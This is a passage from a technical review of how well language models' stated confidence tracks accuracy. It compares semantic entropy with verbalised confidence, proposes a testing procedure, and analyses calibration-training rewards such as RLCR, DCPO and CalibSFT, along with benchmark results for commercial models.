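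The model's stated confidence barely changed, staying above 90 whether the answer was right or wrong, so its stability doesn't show that the model understood the questions better. The AUROC of stated confidence was poor throughout. Even on the mixed set, semantic entropy identified wrong answers much better (AUROC 0.725 against 0.558). Errors on open questions reduce the performance of semantic entropy, but far less than near-constant high values reduce that of stated confidence.

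Confidence ratings from a second turn fell by 9 points as the number of correct answers grew. This is more surprising, because confidence in one answer, taken literally, shouldn't depend on how many others are also right. Good alternative answers seem to lower the rating even when they are correct, so stated confidence reflects some of the spread among answers that entropy measures.

Wang, Ni and colleagues propose a correction that adds up the probabilities the model assigned to its sampled answers, without rescaling them to total 1. The sum is high when most of the probability falls on a few answers, such as two suitable drugs. When the model is guessing at a year, its probability is spread over many answers, so the sampled ones add up to less. The correction raised AUROC on the mixed set to 0.767. It can't help when the model splits most of its probability between one right answer and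 one wrong one, because the sum is high then too.

### Whether extra compute explains the difference

Podolak and Verma's claim that semantic entropy did well because it used more tokens is hard to test on their own data, since their two methods scored different answers. Del and colleagues provide a better test, because they took both signals from the same runs. They had gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 answer every question ten times, with a full chain of thought and a stated confidence each time. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs to see how each signal improved with more samples.

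They measured agreement with self-consistency instead of semantic entropy, but with two samples both measures put the questions in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. Self-consistency is 1 and entropy is 0 when the two answers agree, and they are 0.5 and 0.69 nats when the answers differ.

The combination rule is a simple average:

combined score = ½ × share of samples giving the most common answer + ½ × average confidence stated in those samples

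Suppose both runs answer 204, with 90% and 80% confidence. The share is 1, the average confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the second run answers 210 instead, the two answers tie and the researchers pick one at random. Picking 204 gives a share of 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 and a combined score of 0.7.

With two runs, this rule mostly sorts questions by agreement, then by stated confidence within each group. Agreement adds 0.25 to the score, and only a difference of more than 50 points in stated confidence can outweigh that. This probably helps explain why other weights worked almost as well as equal ones.

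The table gives average AUROCs. "STEM" covers science, engineering, health and economics but not mathematics, and "humanities" includes law and business.

| Runs | Signal | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| 2 | Stated confidence | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| 2 | Agreement | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| 2 | Combined | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
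| 8 | Stated confidence | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| 8 | Agreement | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| 8 | Combined | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The gain from combining the signals can't come from extra compute, because all the rows for two runs use the same tokens and differ only in how the researchers scored the output. Two runs with a combined score also did better than eight runs with either signal alone, even though eight runs use four times as much compute.

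The paper's headline gain of up to 12 points is the average for mathematics, and it compares two combined runs with a single run. Over all 17 tasks, the same comparison gives an average gain of about 7.5 points. Against stated confidence from the same two runs, the average gain is about 5.6 points.

Stated confidence and agreement between runs probably each contain information that the other lacks. Combining two noisy measures of the same thing can also improve accuracy, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain here. Averaging eight stated confidences should remove most of the noise that varies between runs, yet combining both signals from only two runs still did better. The advantage of combining also remained at eight runs, when agreement had many more possible values and needed less help breaking ties. The signals do overlap, since the correlation between them rose as the number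 of samples increased.

### Mathematics and other fields

Del and colleagues report that the signals combine best in mathematics, where the gain over a single run was 12.9 points, compared with 6.4 in each of the other two fields. They suggest this is because developers train reasoning models mostly on mathematical problems whose answers a program can check.

Most of this difference comes from the AIME, which supplied only 60 of the roughly 2,700 mathematics problems but counts for a third of the average. Stated confidence did badly on it, with an AUROC of 0.672 from two runs, and adding agreement raised this to 0.895. On the other two mathematics sets, combining the two measures gained 4.4 and 5.8 points over stated confidence from the same two runs, about the same as in STEM (4.4) and the humanities (4.5). A simpler prompt also substantially improved the models' stated confidence on the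 AIME.

The finding that extra runs help more in mathematics is better supported. Going from one run to eight raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 6 and 9 points on the two larger mathematics sets, compared with less than 5 on average elsewhere. In law, eight runs raised the AUROC of stated confidence only from 0.574 to 0.594, while that of agreement reached 0.668.

Whether agreement beats stated confidence also depends on the model and on how it uses its tokens. In one comparison at equal token counts, Del and colleagues found agreement was a much weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. Many short answers may therefore reveal uncertainty better than a few long ones, which would help explain semantic entropy's success on R1-32B.

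Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among samples clearly outperformed stated confidence in small non-reasoning models. They measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well a signal separates high-accuracy questions from low-accuracy ones. Agreement among ten samples had a resolution of 0.064, twice that of stated confidence (0.032). The true gap is probably larger, because they rescaled each signal separately for each model and test set, so even a constant rating would have gained some resolution from differences in difficulty between sets.

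### Signals that move independently

If stated confidence and other confidence signals reflected one underlying belief, they would rise and fall together. Tran tested this by measuring four signals before and after a user's follow-up message. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average token probability of its answer rose by 0.14. The score from a probe trained on activations from the first answer rose by 0.15, and P(True) barely changed. When the user suggested a wrong answer instead, P(True) fell by 0.26 and token probability rose slightly.

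The exact pattern appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B, but the signals also disagreed in other models. Some of the disagreement arises because the model can copy an answer already in the conversation, which raises that answer's token probability without any new evidence. Tran expects semantic entropy to behave like token probability here but didn't test this. If Tran is right, semantic entropy computed from samples taken later in a conversation would make the model look too certain.

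The timing of the measurement can reverse which measure performs better. Before the user suggested a wrong answer, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564 and token probability had 0.852. Afterwards, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.729 compared with 0.630.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for similar gaps within chains of thought. They measured faithful calibration, the match between how certain a model sounds and how certain it is internally. For each step of a chain, another model rated the decisiveness of the wording, D, from 0 to 1. The researchers also estimated the model's internal confidence, C, on the same scale. The faithfulness of the step is

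F = 1 − |D − C|

A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 therefore scores 0.7. The researchers estimated C in three ways: from the model's hidden activations and token probabilities together, from token probabilities alone, and by counting how many of ten fresh continuations of the chain were consistent with the original step.

The three estimates led to different conclusions about the same chains. An 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 was more faithful than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ by the first two estimates, but slightly less faithful by the third. Over whole chains, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities and only 0.10 with the one from fresh continuations. Confident wording was therefore a very weak predictor of whether the model would write something similar if it tried again.

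Training can also make a model's wording more hesitant without changing its internal confidence, as estimated from its activations. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on long reasoning chains, the decisiveness of its wording on SuperGPQA fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while the activation-based estimate stayed above 0.9.

These results bear only indirectly on semantic entropy and stated percentages. Gani and colleagues rated wording instead of numbers, and they used fresh continuations to test whether a step is stable rather than whether the final answers agree. Their faithfulness score also depends on how they scaled each estimate to between 0 and 1. For token probabilities, they divided the raw value by 8 and capped the result at 1, and a different divisor would have changed every gap. The choice of scaling affects the rank correlations less.

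### How to separate the two signals

Whether token probability or stated confidence looks like the better signal can depend on the text that comes before the answer when token probability is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang changed only that text and kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

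Asking for confidence explained little of this shift. An instruction to give only a short guess brought the two signals almost level by itself. The study didn't measure semantic entropy, but sampling uses the same token probabilities, so entropy probably depends on the prompt too.

A fair comparison has to settle these choices in advance. The following procedure would work for any set of questions with known answers.

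1. Sample without asking for confidence. Put each question to the model ten times, in separate conversations, so that no earlier answer is there to copy. The request for confidence might itself change the answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this, which removes the request and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

2. Group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy. Check some of the groups by hand for answers that differ only in precision, such as a year and a full date. Analyse questions with several correct answers separately.

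3. Fix one answer to each question, taken from an extra run. Calculate the share of the ten samples that agree with it, as Meyer and colleagues did with three samples. Entropy describes the question and stated confidence describes the answer, so this share is needed to tell whether a difference comes from sampling or just from that mismatch. Keep the exact wording too. Kim and Kang found that replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another changed stated confidence by 0.114 on average, about twice the gap between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

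4. Ask for confidence in the fixed answer in a separate call. For reasoning models, Kumaran included the chain of thought along with the question and answer. Always attribute the answer to the same speaker, because of the ownership effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Use more than one form of the question. Meyer and colleagues, for example, also asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, three forms of the question gave ratings with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25.

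5. Match the token budgets. Count every token, including those used for grouping answers and for reading the chain of thought again. If sampling costs more, spend the difference on further ratings and average them. Try both a few long chains and many short ones at the same total cost, and score both signals on the same fixed answers.

6. Test what each signal predicts when the other is held constant.

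The last step can start with simple subsets. On questions where all ten samples agree, entropy is always zero. If stated confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones there, it contains information that entropy lacks, and it helps identify errors the model repeats in every sample. We can then check whether entropy separates right from wrong among answers with a stated confidence of exactly 95%, which is often a large group. These subsets need to be fairly big, because with 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.65 has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

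For the whole set, a logistic regression does the same job:

log odds that the answer is right = a + b × entropy + c × stated confidence

If c is close to zero, stated confidence adds little once entropy is known. The model should be fitted on some of the questions and tested on the rest, with and without the last term. It also needs a term for each test set, because otherwise both signals can look informative just by distinguishing easy sets from hard ones. This effect can be large. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between stated confidence and an internal probe, which rose to 0.83 when they rescaled the signals separately for each model and test set.

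A signal can predict correctness well by itself and still add little to another signal. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added stated confidence to a score based on the geometry of a model's reasoning. On the medical questions in MedQA, Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 alone, but adding it to the geometry score raised that score's AUROC by only 0.002. On MMLU-Pro, adding Claude's stated confidence raised it by 0.112.

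## Whether training can make verbalised confidence match accuracy

Most of the models discussed so far were never rewarded for stating their confidence accurately. Reasoning models are usually trained with a reward, z, that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The stated confidence, c, does not affect z, so the reward does not correct it. A lucky guess also earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake.

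Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. Since accuracy and ECE add up to 100%, the model must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every answer. It had not been trained to state its confidence, and the researchers obtained a figure by adding an unfinished sentence to its reply, which may have made the numbers more extreme. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered the ECE to 0.34.

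It is less clear that this training makes stated confidence worse. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that it increases overconfidence, and the token probabilities of their model, Qwen3-8B, did become more overconfident. But over five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Stated confidence also became worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. In the HotpotQA experiment, ECE fell on the training task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other subjects, where accuracy had hardly changed.

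### A reward for truthful numbers

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (c − z)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. For a fixed answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the truthful number is the best one to state. With p = 0.3:

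- Stating 0.9 costs 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.
- Stating 0.3 costs 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. If the penalty were used alone, though, a model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. The z term in the reward removes this incentive. With truthful confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0 for a deliberate mistake, 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

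Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, and a model that honestly states 30% confidence loses 0.61 points on average. That exceeds the average of 0.3 points it gains for correctness, so it would again score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The derivation shows which stated confidence maximises expected reward, but a model can only state p if it can estimate it. A model that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones maximises expected reward by always stating its average accuracy, which doesn't improve discrimination.

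### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model learned to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence score.

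| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

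The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. RLCR matched or beat it using a single model, and lost only about a point of accuracy on HotpotQA. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still high.

With training on mathematics instead, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, so the written solutions contained information that RLCR's stated confidence did not reflect. A version of RLCR that first imitated uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek R1 also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

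Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Telling the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis cut its output from 249 tokens to 113 and raised ECE only to 0.09. Separate analyses of the same answer also tended to produce similar confidence scores.

### Separate training for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for both accuracy and calibration puts the two goals in conflict. If an overconfident model states higher confidence on the attempts that are more often right, training can lower its average confidence by making those attempts rarer, which also lowers accuracy.

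DCPO trains confidence separately from reasoning. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for a correct answer, and the confidence tokens only for how close the stated number is to a target. That target combines the success rate over eight attempts at the question with whether the attempt being scored was correct. Over the five mathematics sets, DCPO reached an ECE of 0.128 and an accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 0.139 and 56.5% for RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's ECE was 0.258 and its accuracy 57.3%.

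The theoretical argument applies less well to RLCR than Ma and colleagues suggest. Their proof concerns a penalty on the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, whereas RLCR scores each attempt. Under RLCR a right answer never earns less than 0 and a wrong one never earns more, so a wrong attempt can't score higher than a right one. Other experiments with plain RLCR also found no large loss of accuracy. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, Damani and colleagues' models were less than a percentage point less accurate on the kind of question they trained on. On other subjects, the model trained on HotpotQA was 2.3 points more accurate and the one trained on mathematics was 1.6 points less accurate. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy in mathematics was 65.3%, against 64.2% after training that rewarded only right answers.

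DCPO's reward can lead to overconfidence because it uses the absolute distance between stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of attempts at a question succeed, and the target gives equal weight to that success rate and to whether the attempt was right. The target is then 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which attempts failed, it minimises the average distance by always stating 0.85, so it would learn to overstate its confidence by 15 points.

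### Why the starting range matters

A reward can only act on numbers that the model actually states. The off-the-shelf models that Wang and colleagues examined stated less than 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, so low numbers rarely get the chance to earn a reward. The push that training gives to a particular number is, on average,

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

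Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and a model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. The push from training towards 30% depends on how often the model already states it. If it states 30% half of the time, the push is 0.106. If it does so 2% of the time, the push is 0.008, about a thirteenth as strong, even though 30% is better than 95% by the same amount in both cases. At the lower rate, 30% would not appear at all in 85% of groups of eight attempts.

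After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's confidence changed too little with difficulty. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath set, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.8%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7 points. Given the ECEs of 0.075 and 0.231, this means the model was about 7 points underconfident on MATH-500 and 22 points overconfident on MinervaMath.

Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC fell during training with RLCR and two other methods, but on their test sets RLCR raised the average AUROC in mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. Training used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes ranking harder and may explain the difference. So the reward alone taught the model to separate correct answers from wrong ones by confidence, though less well than it could have.

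Their remedy is a preliminary stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT:

1. The model attempts each of about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times.
2. Each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own outcome. If 15 of the 50 attempts succeed, right attempts get (0.3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and wrong ones get (0.3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.15. The average target is still 0.3.
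3. The researchers draw 349 attempts for each of 100 target values, so that low numbers are as common as high ones.
4. The model learns to imitate the confidence in every attempt, but the reasoning and answer only in the right ones.

Reinforcement learning follows as usual. The table compares results with and without this stage and includes ReDoubt, a method that trains reasoning first and then only the confidence.

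| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other subjects accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
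| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.739 |

Two other methods also improved, and none of the five lost accuracy on average. On MinervaMath, the extra stage cut RLCR's ECE from 0.231 to 0.120. Starting from CalibSFT also adds training, so the wider spread of numbers may not account for the whole gain.

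CalibSFT doesn't replace the reward. By itself, it raised ECE on GSM8K's easy arithmetic problems from 0.034 to 0.306. The model got 94.6% of them right, so an error that large must be underconfidence, probably because step 3 had made low confidence scores much more common than wrong answers on such problems. RLCR then lowered ECE to 0.028.

### Teaching a model its own success rate

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also found a shortage of low confidence scores, using a different method. It tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model without reasoning training, to state in one reply the confidence that ten sampled answers would indicate. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence reports were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.554.

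The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and the model was trained to write its most common answer followed by that target. The plan, registered in advance along with criteria for success, kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Nearly all of these had high targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the project failed under its registered criteria.

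An unplanned second attempt used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups, stating 5% confidence on 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% on 498, of which 77.1% were right. Both confidence levels were about 17 or 18 points off, but relabelling them would remove this error. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. It had fallen just as far in the first attempt, when the model was trained only on right answers, so imitating wrong answers can't be the main reason for the drop.

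The study describes the target as self-consistency, but it is actually based on the model's success rate, which requires an answer key. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times is perfectly self-consistent, yet its target here would be 5%. The use of an answer key also explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, far above what agreement between samples achieves alone. The model learned to predict its success rate, which is more useful to a user but shows little about whether it can sense how much its own answers vary.

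### What changes inside the model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked for the effects of calibration training inside Llama 3.1 8B. Their reward, an expanded form of RLCR's, is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. On factual questions, training changed accuracy only slightly (34.5% to 35.8%) but cut average confidence from 87% to 40% and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

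The pooled ECE understates the miscalibration because underconfidence on one dataset cancels out overconfidence on another. The trained model got 68.4% right on TriviaQA with an average confidence of about 48%, and 28.0% right on 2WikiMultihopQA with an average confidence of about 44%. As with RLCR on the mathematics sets, confidence varied less across datasets than accuracy did.

Still, training did more than lower every confidence score. In a separate comparison, temperature scaling reduced the untrained model's ECE to between 0.166 and 0.185, but more than half of its wrong answers still had confidence above 0.5. After training, ECE was 0.036 and only 3.2% of wrong answers had confidence above 0.5.

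Guo and colleagues compared the model's activations at the confidence number before and after training. They used centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, meaning that the same examples lie close together. It stayed near 1 in every layer. Among the output tokens, the confidence digit changed most. By contrast, training the model to write a warning marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable changed the later layers' activations considerably, even though the weights moved by similar amounts in both cases.

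The researchers conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the model already had. The evidence is suggestive, but a measure of overall geometry can miss a small change in one direction among thousands, and such a change is enough to move stated confidence from 90% to 30%. Similar geometry before and after training also doesn't show that the original structure tracked correctness rather than something else, such as the topic of the question.

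In another test, Guo and colleagues replaced the activations at a single position. This had almost no effect at the confidence digit but a much larger effect at random points in the reasoning. They infer that the model builds up its confidence as it reasons and only expresses it at the end, though they treat the result as supporting evidence because the test altered one token at a time.

### Commercial models in July 2026

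Developers of commercial models rarely disclose whether they train for accurate confidence, but outsiders can test the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 such models, counting GPT-5's three effort settings separately, on their 200 private questions. A quarter of the questions were about facts that a model has no way of knowing. The tasks included solving puzzles, doing calculations and identifying words at a given place in well-known books. A human volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with a minute for each.

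The last column below adds a baseline calculated from each accuracy a. It is the Brier score for stating a as the confidence every time, which equals a(1 − a).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
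| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
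| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on Brier score to three decimals, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so Gemini should have scored better if its confidence were equally good. Claude's stated confidence improved on its constant baseline by 0.079, compared with only 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the volunteer, who improved more than any model.

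ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing. That comparison is too harsh, because a known one-in-four chance is easier to score well on than a chance near one half. Against the constant baseline, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were about level.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should if they were guessing. They were right far more often than that, so some of the answers must have been guessable from the options. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

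### A signal revealed or a signal built

Training on right and wrong answers could connect a model's stated confidence to a signal it already has. It could also teach the model new clues, such as which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. These clues should help mostly on questions like those in training, whereas an existing signal should carry over to other subjects.

The results suggest that models learn some clues specific to their training data and some that apply more widely. Training with RLCR on HotpotQA raised AUROC on six other datasets from 0.54 to 0.68, which is hard to explain by clues specific to HotpotQA. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR raised AUROC by about 10 points in mathematics but only 4 elsewhere. CalibSFT alone raised it by 8 points in mathematics and lowered it by 4 or 5 elsewhere, so much of what those models learned was apparently specific to mathematics.

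Llama's nearly unchanged activations fit the encouraging part of the internal-readout view, which is that models already have information about whether their answers are right. Gemma 3 4B fits it too. Before any training, a probe on its activations could predict which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 its stated confidence reached after training. Training therefore didn't need to create new information to produce that improvement. But if only training connects this signal to the stated confidence, the untrained model can't have been reporting it.

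That leaves more room for the view that untrained models state high confidence out of learned habit. Rewards and fine-tuning changed stated confidence by tens of points with little effect on accuracy, as one would expect of a habit. Small training sets were enough for Gemma and in *ADVICE*, which suggests that the habit is shallow. Stated confidence also stayed high under RLCR, which fits the view because a model that rarely states anything else has little chance to learn otherwise. The evidence gives less support to a version of the view in which models have no more accurate confidence to report.

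Self-sampling is not a general requirement for informative confidence. After training, Gemma gave informative confidence immediately after a short answer, without writing out alternatives. The RLCR model's stated confidence also stayed fairly well calibrated without the uncertainty analysis, although the model still reasoned before answering. Writing out alternatives may still be the best way to get useful confidence from a model such as R1-32B, which never had this kind of training.

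A more direct test would compare the trained model's stated confidence with a probe on the untrained model, using a subject absent from both the confidence training and the probe's training data. If the stated confidence were clearly better than the probe at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, training would probably have added something the untrained model lacked.
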